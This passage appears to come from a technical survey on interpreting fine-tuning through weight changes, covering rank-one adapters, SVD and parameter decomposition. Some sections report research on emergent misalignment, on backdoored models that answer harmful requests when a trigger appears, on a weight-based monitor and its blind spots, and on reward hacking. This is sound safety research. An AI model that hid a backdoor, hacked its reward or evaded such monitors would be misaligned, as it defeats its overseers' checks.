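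Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of relevant directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing Nadaf's directions from the weight updates instead also had almost no effect. This makes sense if the updates can write in other directions and later layers convert the result into Nadaf's directions.

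The successful intervention also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice in its training data, with the rate falling from 90% to zero. The intervention may have blocked most of what the model would have learned, not just the spread to other topics.

Some evidence also suggests that separate runs use the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three rank-32 versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked heads by how far each moved the original model towards a misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads lowered misalignment from 39% to 23%, from 51% to 13% and from 42% to 11%. Restoring random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine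 prompts.

### Adapters trained to reason

A rank-one adapter is convenient to study because its activity at each token is a single number, v·x. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used such adapters to study reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They gave each of the seven weight matrices in every layer its own rank-one adapter. The 448 adapters together had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

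| Test | Original | Rank-one adapters | All weights trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares are rough, especially for AIME, which has 30 problems, so the difference between 50% and 60% is three correct answers. Still, most of the improvement doesn't require a high-rank change to any one matrix.

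Ward and colleagues labeled the adapters by giving a language model the 64 passages that activated each one most. The model rated 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. Some adapters responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking a step, and others to single-letter variables. The adapters responded more often than neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions and the language of reasoning.

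Having only one read direction therefore doesn't make an adapter easy to interpret. Training adjusts the adapter to improve predictions, and its read direction v may do that by responding to several unrelated things. Ward and colleagues next trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers at once. It found about 2,000 features, and the language model rated 62% of them as having one clear meaning. Most of the readable units were patterns across many adapters rather than individual outer products.

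Removing the attention adapters made the model worse, though it still beat the original. The model did very poorly without the MLP adapters, falling below the original on one of the three tests. The largest effects came from adapters on the gate matrix, which feeds the MLP layer's activation function. These adapters change which neurons are active, so they don't act as simple steering vectors in the residual stream.

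These experiments don't confirm the labels of individual adapters. When Ward and colleagues steered the model along the adapters' directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. They call the results inconclusive. The labels describe the inputs each adapter responds to, and we still lack good evidence of what its output does.

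### Monitoring a model through its weight changes

Analysts often have a fine-tuned model and its original version but not the training data. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and take the SVD of each difference. They keep the 20 strongest write directions from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix. They then run a monitor that records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction as the model processes ordinary text. The monitor flags any input that falls outside these ranges, then widens them to include it. If n inputs come from the same source, the newest has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction, ignoring ties. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as the monitor processes more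 text.

They tested this on backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor caught 93–100% of the triggered responses, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it caught 67%. The paper's headline range omits this case, though its results table includes it. Zhong and Raghunathan think the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the text they used to set the normal ranges. A different set of trigger words gave a much better result.

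Results were more mixed for models that developers had trained to forget a subject. The monitor detected 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and computer security in a third.

The directions can also suggest what to look for in a model. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model describe the texts at the extremes of each direction in three popular chat models. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, they appeared in 50% of Qwen's answers, 26% of OLMo's and 6% of Llama's. This is a good test because it checks a prediction from the weight directions against the models' behaviour. But such an audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the texts the analyst runs,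 so it will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

Subtracting the original weights matters, because when the researchers took the SVD of the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. A related study, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), reports that the strongest directions of weight changes drifted more when a model was learning to exploit flaws in its reward than during clean training.

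### Does ordinary fine-tuning make simple changes?

If fine-tuning with a rank-one adapter produces a behavior, a rank-one change is enough to produce it. Training all the weights could still produce a higher-rank change, because full training doesn't limit the rank.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the two methods change weights differently. It compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. LoRA introduced strong new singular vectors unlike those of the original matrix, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning didn't, even when both methods performed equally well. Adding a large outer product to a matrix can easily have this effect, because the outer product's write direction may become one of the strongest directions in the new matrix. The choice of method may also create some of the behaviour under study. *Subliminal Learning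 is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this happens in subliminal learning, where one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

The best evidence that ordinary training can make simple changes comes from reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights and took the SVD of each matrix's change. They kept only the term with the largest singular value, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. They report that this recovered more than 99% of the reasoning gains. Their measure, however, divides the reduced model's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, the original model would already score 89%. The percentage therefore overstates how much of the gain one term recovers,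 though the result is still striking where the gains were large.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that the strongest rank-one term accounts for only a small part of the weight change and would have little effect if it weren't enlarged. So the full change isn't close to rank one, although the enlarged term can substitute for it on reasoning tests.

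Cai and colleagues found no such result for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning more closely with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Both methods started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of the terms in each matrix's change and scaled them up to the size of the original change.

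| Training | Test | Before | Full change | Strongest 1%, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Enlarging the terms could explain part of the collapse. The supervised change was about 17 times larger overall than the distillation change. In a typical matrix, its 16 strongest terms held only 15% of the squared size, compared with 29% for distillation, so they had to be scaled up by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 1.9. Accuracy fell far below its starting point, which suggests that the enlarged terms did damage in addition to any effect of leaving out useful terms. Testing the same terms at their original size would help separate these two effects.

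The evidence that full weight changes are simple is weakest for supervised fine-tuning, the method that Ward and colleagues and the emergent misalignment researchers used in their adapter studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that emergent misalignment occurs with several fine-tuning methods, so the behaviour isn't just a product of rank-one adapters, though the mechanism could still differ. However, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor caught 93–100% of triggered responses in backdoored models whose weights were all trained by supervised fine-tuning. The strongest directions of those weight changes evidently carry information about what the models learned, though the monitor used 40 directions per layer rather than one.

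Even in reinforcement learning, a rank-one adapter doesn't simply find the strongest term of the full change. Ye and colleagues trained both and compared them layer by layer. The write directions matched better than the read directions. They explain this through the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights. For one token with input x, let g be the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of the matrix's output. The gradients are then

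for W: g xᵀ; for u: (v·x)g; for v: (g·u)x

Each token therefore pushes the write direction along g and the read direction along x. Ye and colleagues argue that g is fairly consistent during reinforcement learning, while x varies widely with the text, so different training methods produce less similar read directions than write directions. An analyst who labels an adapter's read direction may therefore be describing something that full training would not have learned.

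## How can rank-one pieces be learned instead of computed by algebra?

A rank-one adapter is a single outer product by design. An ordinary weight matrix can be split into outer products in infinitely many ways, and the SVD gives one of them regardless of how the model uses the pieces. Parameter decomposition takes this use into account by training a set of pieces that add up to the weights, while favouring sets in which the model needs only a few pieces on any given input.

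This approach assumes that a model uses only some of its knowledge on any given input. For example, a language model may store the fact that the sky is blue in a separable part of its weights, and removing that part should make no difference on a text about tax law. The approach would find no such parts if every part of the weights mattered on every input.

### Five features in two dimensions

The developers of these methods first tried them on networks small enough for a person to work out what the pieces should be. The simplest is the toy model of superposition:

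x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x has five entries, one for each feature, and most of them are usually zero. W maps the input to two dimensions, Wᵀ maps the result back to five, and the network is trained to reproduce its input. After training, the five columns of W form the pentagon described earlier.

If only feature c is active, the network uses only column c of W. The natural pieces are therefore the five outer products w_c e_cᵀ, where w_c is column c and e_c has a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Each piece reads one feature and writes that feature's direction in the plane. When one feature is active, its piece alone gives almost the same output as all of W, because the ReLU removes the interference between features.

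As with the three evenly spaced features earlier, the SVD can't return these pieces, because W has only two rows. If the columns have length one and form a perfect pentagon, one of many valid SVDs is

W = (1, 0)(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95)ᵀ

The first term reads all five features and the second reads four of them. If feature 2 is active, the network needs both terms. The SVD has fewer pieces in total, but the network uses all of them on almost every input.

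The correct factorisation here is the trivial one, W·I, because the features are the entries of the input. Someone who knew that could write it down at once, but nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so the test is whether a method can find the five pieces without this information.

### Estimating which pieces matter

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD splits a network's weights into components. Each component is a full set of weights for the whole network, so it can describe a computation spread over several layers. Training pushes the components to add up to the network's weights. It also penalises the singular values of each component's matrices, which favours components that have low rank and involve few layers.

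To keep the number of active components small, APD estimates how much each component matters on a given input. The estimate comes from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each weight. APD then runs the network with only the k components that have the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the original output.

On the pentagon, APD found the five columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones, but they were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues describe training in this small setting as very brittle. Training was more reliable with 40 features in 10 dimensions, where the columns were 6.5% too short.

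APD was impractical for larger models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The analyst also has to choose k beforehand, which requires knowing roughly how many mechanisms the model uses at once. Finally, APD relies on gradients, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely.

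### Learning which pieces can go

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces the full-size components with subcomponents, each of which is one outer product u_c v_cᵀ in one weight matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which the pentagon example requires. If a computation needs several subcomponents, an analyst has to group them afterwards.

Instead of estimating importance from gradients, SPD gives each subcomponent a score from 0 to 1 for each input, called its causal importance g. A score of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the network's output, and a score of 1 means that it has to stay. Trying every removal would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a small neural network for each subcomponent to predict its score from its reading, v_c · x.

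The scores then determine how far SPD may turn each subcomponent down. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

A subcomponent's mask can be anything from its score g to 1, so it is always 1 when g = 1 and can fall as low as 0 when g = 0. SPD replaces the weight matrix with Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, runs the network and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty pushes the scores towards zero. If the score of a necessary subcomponent falls, random masks damage the output, so a score should stay high only where the output depends on its subcomponent. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from the company where SPD's developers now work, compares this to a game of Jenga.

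On the pentagon, SPD could use 20 subcomponents, but it used only five, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The five had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true columns and were less than 1% too short. Selecting subcomponents by use therefore recovered five directions from a rank-two matrix and removed nearly all of APD's shrinkage.

The right answer is less clear in a second toy model, which has 50 neurons and learns to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. Both methods split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each input. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, but SPD split it into 50. Many of those 50 were active even when only one input was non-zero, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the output matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50. They attribute APD's result to a badly chosen k.

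I find their explanation plausible, but they were unsure beforehand which answer was correct. SPD itself split the output matrix into roughly 100 pieces when they raised the penalty on the scores. In 2026, Braun and colleagues found that such splitting largely disappeared once they stopped masks from going slightly below zero. The pentagon is better evidence for the method because the correct answer follows from how the network works and doesn't depend on anyone's decomposition.

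### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

A weaker rule would require only that the output stay the same when one removes all the unimportant pieces together. As we saw at the start, that rule can miss two pieces that cancel each other. It also allows a much worse decomposition, described by Braun and colleagues, in which each text in the training data has its own made-up piece. That piece produces the model's output on that text, and its importance is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Each text then needs only one piece, and the output matches the model's exactly. But these pieces form a lookup table of the model's answers, and one could construct them without looking inside the model.

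Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a smaller version of this problem. When given more features, they often split a broad feature into several narrow ones, and the number of features seems to depend on the tool.

To see how the stricter rule prevents this, take a matrix that copies everything in a plane, the 2-by-2 identity. Two perpendicular pieces add up to it, and most inputs need both. Suppose a method tries to save one by using a specialised piece d dᵀ for each direction d in which inputs occur. Since (d dᵀ)d = d, one piece is now enough for each input. Let the directions be

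d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

On the input d₁, the first piece alone gives the correct output, (1, 0). But the other two have an importance of zero, so the masks may leave either of them on. With the second piece also on, the output is (1.25, −0.43), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. The specialised pieces also add up to 1.5 times the identity. If we scale them down so that they sum to the identity, no piece gives the correct output on its own.

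Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ in the pentagon network. SPD again found five subcomponents for W but only two for the identity matrix, although five features pass through it. APD failed on this network.

The result also changes how to interpret the earlier example, in which a matrix reads three features and writes them back. That matrix equals 1.5 times the identity, so it turns d₁ into 1.5d₁, while the piece d₁d₁ᵀ alone gives only d₁. Unless later layers ignore the difference, the network needs the other pieces too. Parameter decomposition would therefore describe the matrix as two pieces in constant use instead of one piece per feature. Their directions would still be arbitrary, because many pairs add up to the same matrix and the network always uses both pieces. Choosing pieces by when the network uses them separates mechanisms used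 at different times, but it doesn't determine the directions within a mechanism of rank higher than one.

The stricter rule also has the practical advantage that explanations of single texts can be combined into an explanation of many. Suppose one set of pieces is enough to explain the output on one text, and another set is enough for a second. If the pieces outside each set are harmless to that text's output in any combination, the two sets together will reproduce the output on both texts.

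### First trials on transformers

SPD's importance networks each took one token at a time as input, which is a limitation in a transformer. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager", but a network given only the word "bank" assigns both occurrences the same score. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the scores could depend on the surrounding text.

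They tested this on a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. Its input is a string of random tokens in which a special token occurs twice, the second time at the end. The model has to output the target, which is the token that followed the first occurrence. This task requires an induction circuit like the one that completed "Aunt Sally".

The decomposition matched the expected two-step circuit. Each query and key matrix needed only one subcomponent, as did the first head's value matrix. The second head's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, about five at a time, presumably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The first head's key subcomponent lined up each token with the position after it. When Christensen and Smith removed the position information from the target token's query, its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

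They also compared SPD with an SVD of the same weights. At each step, they compared the smallest remaining singular term of each matrix and deleted the one whose removal changed the output least. They continued for as long as the output stayed close to the original. SPD needed fewer pieces to match the output. The comparison is a little unfair to the SVD, because the procedure always deletes the smallest term in a matrix first, and we have seen that small terms in attention heads can be important.

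Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the model's weights are irrelevant, so training can use them to form a mechanism that GPT-2 doesn't have, such as a subcomponent in the last layer that writes "golf". Such a subcomponent would need few others to produce the answer, but it would reveal nothing about GPT-2. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time and left the rest of the original model in place.

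The final decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing the corresponding directions from the original weights sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer.

They suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts, but I think the evidence is too weak to support that. A piece that helps the model recognise the name "Woods" would pass the same tests, because answering the question about the most famous golfer doesn't require reading the name. Checking whether the model could still answer other questions about Woods, such as his nationality, would help distinguish storing the facts from recognising the name.

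### Searching for the worst removal

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Braun and colleagues published in 2026, is the version that they scaled up to a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

When the subcomponents don't quite add up to W, the remainder Δ makes up the difference. Its causal importance is always zero, so the model has to work without it.

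A single transformer now predicts all the importance scores. It receives the inputs to every weight matrix at every token and returns a score for each subcomponent at each token. The masks follow the same formula as in SPD, so the model effectively runs with different weight matrices at different tokens.

The dimensions given in the paper imply that the importance network has more than 500 million parameters, compared with about 28 million in the model's own weights outside the embedding. A network that large might be able to compute the right answer itself and convey it through its choice of pieces. The masks limit this because they lie between g and 1, so the importance network can guarantee that a piece stays on but can't force it to stay off. Braun and colleagues note that training with the importance scores themselves as masks could give an almost perfect output without capturing any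 more of the original computation.

But random masks enforce the rule only on average. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant pieces each change the logit of some token by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the changes cancel. Random masks typically leave an error of about 0.3. If we keep every piece that raises the logit and remove every piece that lowers it, the error is 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150. Random sampling would almost never find that combination.

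VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible. It can't change a piece with an importance of 1. In each training step, it takes three small steps that increase the error, and it starts the next batch of text from its current values of r instead of resetting them. Braun and colleagues found that without this adversary, training produced decompositions that performed well under random masks but failed under carefully chosen ones.

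The full training objective has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the adversary's masks | Unimportant pieces are removable even in bad combinations |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | The output also holds up on average, and training doesn't stall early |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g^p over all pieces and tokens | Each token needs few pieces |
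| Frequency minimality | Pieces that the model needs very often | Each piece does one job |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ | The pieces themselves add up to W |

The exponent p in the third term falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, the penalty for a score of 0.1 is only 0.01, which makes the early stages easier. At p = 0.4, the penalty for the same score is about 0.4, so pushing small scores to zero reduces the penalty much more.

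A perfect adversary would be too strict. In a model with superposition, unused circuits add a little noise to every computation. This noise is normally harmless because it mostly cancels, like the 100 small changes above. But an adversary that could tailor its masks to one text would keep only noise of the same sign, which would add up and ruin the output. A decomposition that most researchers would consider correct would then fail.

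When testing a finished decomposition, Braun and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch. The adversary can still exploit a flaw that appears in many texts, but it can't easily fit the noise in a single one. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and propose judging it by the removals people actually want to make. For example, if someone deletes a model's knowledge of biology, the model should still behave normally on other subjects. That seems a sensible standard for editing, but it doesn't settle how much robustness is needed to support the claim that the pieces are the model's real mechanisms.

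### Why rank one isn't always simple

One might expect a single outer product to be as simple as a piece can get. But two outer products with the same write direction add up to one:

u aᵀ + u bᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ

The same happens if they share a read direction. So two unrelated mechanisms can merge into one rank-one piece. The importance penalty does not favor separating them. If the model never uses both at once, the merged piece is important exactly as often as the two separate pieces combined, so the penalty is the same.

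Braun and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits start or end at the same neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. In practice, they saw signs that some subcomponents did one thing when their reading was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. Singular vectors with two labelled ends, such as fire and ice, have the same ambiguity.

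The frequency term addresses this by charging extra for pieces in frequent use. Let s_c be the sum of g^p for one piece over a batch of text. The penalty is proportional to

Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

If a merged piece is fully important at 500 tokens, it contributes 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480. Two separate pieces with 250 tokens each contribute about 3,990 together, so separating them lowers the total. Braun and colleagues partly justify the formula with an argument from information theory, that a piece used often has to be stored more precisely to keep the total error low. But they chose the formula largely by trial and don't claim it is the best one.

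The frequency term can also split a piece that a person might prefer to keep whole. Suppose a piece writes "pet" whenever it reads "cat" or "dog", and the directions for the two animals are perpendicular. The frequency term favours one piece for cats and another for dogs. The removal rule allows this split, because the dog piece has no effect on a text about cats. Whether this is one mechanism or two depends on how heavily the analyst weights the penalty.

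This kind of splitting should stop once the remaining inputs overlap too much for separate pieces to read them without interference, so the number of pieces in use should level off even if many more are available. Braun and colleagues checked this on a language model by giving VPD half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run. VPD used about the same number each time, whereas transcoders used more features when more were available.

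## Do learned rank-one pieces explain what a language model does?

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on The Pile, a large public text collection. They did not decompose the embedding and unembedding, but split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 of these were in use. An average token used 205, about 2% of the subcomponents in use.

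An SVD of the same matrices would have about 18,400 terms, because each matrix has a rank of up to 768. The pieces in use are too few to add up to the full weights. In the second layer, for example, 848 pieces replace six matrices whose ranks add up to about 4,600. The rest of the weights must lie in the remainder Δ and in pieces that almost never affect the output. If the decomposition is right, the model makes little use of much of what its matrices could do.

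### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Braun and colleagues removed Δ, ran the model with different sets of pieces and measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The last column of the table below shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
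| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increases in loss undo most of the progress made late in training, even though they look small, because loss falls slowly at that stage. The model also does better when the supposedly unneeded pieces are given random strengths than when they are removed, so together those pieces must contribute something.

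The adversary does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masks found in 160 steps make the model much worse than guessing at random. As we saw, a perfect adversary would be too strict a test, and training never included such a long search. Braun and colleagues still think that the decomposition could be made much more robust. They don't know whether it is robust enough now to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model.

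### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, that head is in the second layer and gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly.

The query matrix W_Q holds the queries of all six heads in a layer, so a single piece of it can affect several heads. Take a query piece u_q v_qᵀ and a key piece u_k v_kᵀ. Apart from scaling, they add

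(v_q · x_i)(v_k · x_j) s_h(i − j)

to head h's score between positions i and j. Here s_h is the dot product of head h's portions of u_q and u_k, after the rotary encoding has turned them according to the distance between the tokens. The two readings depend on the text, while s_h depends only on the weights and the distance.

One query piece and one key piece were the largest in their matrices and were necessary at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, their s_h was highest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Because both pieces are active at almost every token, these heads attend to whatever is nearby. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece barely changed it. When Braun and colleagues subtracted only this pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared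 in every head where it had been substantial.

This is good evidence that one pair of outer products performs a computation that a study of separate heads would have described several times. The heads seem to copy different information from the recent tokens, perhaps because a single head can't read enough of it, but the evidence for that is weak.

The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which the model needs at 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes heads attend to the last such token, at distances that vary from head to head. A more specialised query piece responds strongly to most verbs like "is" and "seems", and pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there". The model usually needs this query piece only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. The pairing with "it" is crude, since it also makes heads attend to an unrelated "it" in an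 earlier sentence.

One objection is that the approach separates mechanisms by when the model uses them, so it may fail for mechanisms in use nearly all the time, which could be the most important ones. For example, if further training taught a model to plan or deceive, the circuits responsible might be active at a large share of tokens. VPD's developers reply that the method can find such mechanisms, and they cite the previous-token pair as evidence. They concede that it would struggle if one layer had many circuits and the model used all of them at every token. In less extreme cases, they expect that separating two circuits would lower the training penalty unless the two are always active together, but they don't know whether training would separate them in practice.

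The incentive to separate two mechanisms becomes weak when both are active at most tokens. Suppose a matrix contains two unrelated mechanisms, each active at 10% of tokens. If each piece matches one mechanism, the pieces have a total importance of 0.2 per token. If each piece mixes the two, both pieces matter whenever either mechanism is active, and the total is 0.38. Separating the mechanisms therefore reduces the total by almost half. If each mechanism is active at 90% of tokens, the totals are 1.8 and 1.98, so separating them reduces the total by only 9%.

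### Choosing "her" after "princess"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the pieces behind this prediction, Braun and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and learned new importance scores that only had to keep "her" likely. They did this once with an adversary and once without.

Without the adversary, six pieces were enough, and they form two paths. One path has two pieces in the first MLP layer that respond to "princess" and two attention pieces in the last layer that carry the information that she is female to the position of "lost". The other has two pieces in the third MLP layer that respond to the verb and promote pronouns that could follow it. Removing the last attention piece from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The six pieces also work on "The lady lost", which was not used to choose them.

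But the six pieces fail when the adversary controls the others. When training included the adversary, the method kept 150 pieces. The table gives the probability of "her" in each case.

| Pieces kept | All others off | Others at random strengths | Others set by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Both sets make "her" more likely than the original model does, which is itself a reason for caution. The original model also contains pieces that promote other words and pieces that suppress those words. Switching off all of these pieces removes the competition with "her", but the adversary can switch on the pieces that promote other words and leave off the ones that suppress them.

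The adversary's combinations never occur in normal use, so its success doesn't prove that all 150 pieces contribute to the original prediction. A second example gives more direct evidence. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. When Braun and colleagues removed the relevant attention output pieces in the second layer from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same pieces from the explanation, with all unselected pieces off, it stayed at about 1. An analyst who ran only this last test would have concluded that the second layer's attention didn't matter. Many other circuit-finding methods use masks without an adversary, and Braun and colleagues expect them to have the same problem.

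For "The prince lost", the method kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess example. The six-piece version suggests that "his" is the default, because its pieces respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six pieces, the model predicted "his".

Nobody has explained what all 150 pieces do. The links between them are only gradient-based estimates of how strongly one piece affects another on a particular text. One can't use them to compute the model's output.

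Grouping related pieces might shorten such explanations. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared several ways of grouping the pieces of the same model. Grouping pieces that the model needs at the same time worked better than grouping them by their gradients. For "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the selected groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, and switching on only those groups restored 99.9% of the log-probability lost by switching everything off. The second test uses no adversary, so it may overstate how complete the groups are.

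### Are the pieces better than transcoder features?

When Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD's pieces or transcoders, VPD's pieces increased the loss less for the same number of active parts. This held under three ways of counting, including counting active parameters.

The comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on a range of matched objectives, VPD was no longer better in every case. But the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained on, and VPD did better on objectives it wasn't trained on.

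The researchers also used an intruder test to compare how easy the parts are to interpret. A language model is given several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and must pick out the odd one. This should be easy if the part responds to something coherent. VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by noting that it barely changes the loss. The case for VPD therefore depends more on its pieces being parts of the real weights, which an analyst can remove or change, than on how easy they are to interpret.

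### Editing a model through its pieces

To test this, Braun and colleagues tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ": o". They took a piece in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon and replaced its write direction with the one that promotes "o". The piece already distinguishes colons that start emoticons from colons with other uses, which a simple substitution rule would not do.

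The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning worked better with enough data. A low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit at the same strength, both near the emoticons and in other text. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. Braun and colleagues chose the task because the model had a few pieces specifically for emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such edits are possible.

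A later experiment at Goodfire combined the two approaches by fine-tuning the strengths of existing pieces. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first version adjusted 16 pieces, but most of their labels mentioned foreign languages in general, and the edit often damaged French, Spanish and Italian too. The researcher then kept only the piece whose label mentioned German alone, which was in the last layer's value matrix, so there was a single number to train.

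About four German tokens were enough to reduce the model's German to the level of random guessing, with almost no damage to English. Rank-one adapters on all the matrices needed 32. The best solution reversed the piece by making its strength negative. This left French and Spanish almost unharmed, although the training objective protected only English. The adapters damaged French and Spanish, even when the researcher confined them to the same matrix. Reversing the piece did harm Italian, and a closer look showed that the piece wasn't purely German.

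The comparison of four tokens with 32 favors the method, because the decomposition had already used a great deal of German text to find and label the piece. The effect on French and Spanish is more interesting, because the labels let a person see why the first edit was too broad and predict, mostly correctly, which piece would narrow it.

### Decomposing only what a chosen text needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, much of it used to find pieces that an analyst may not care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the pieces that a model uses on chosen inputs.

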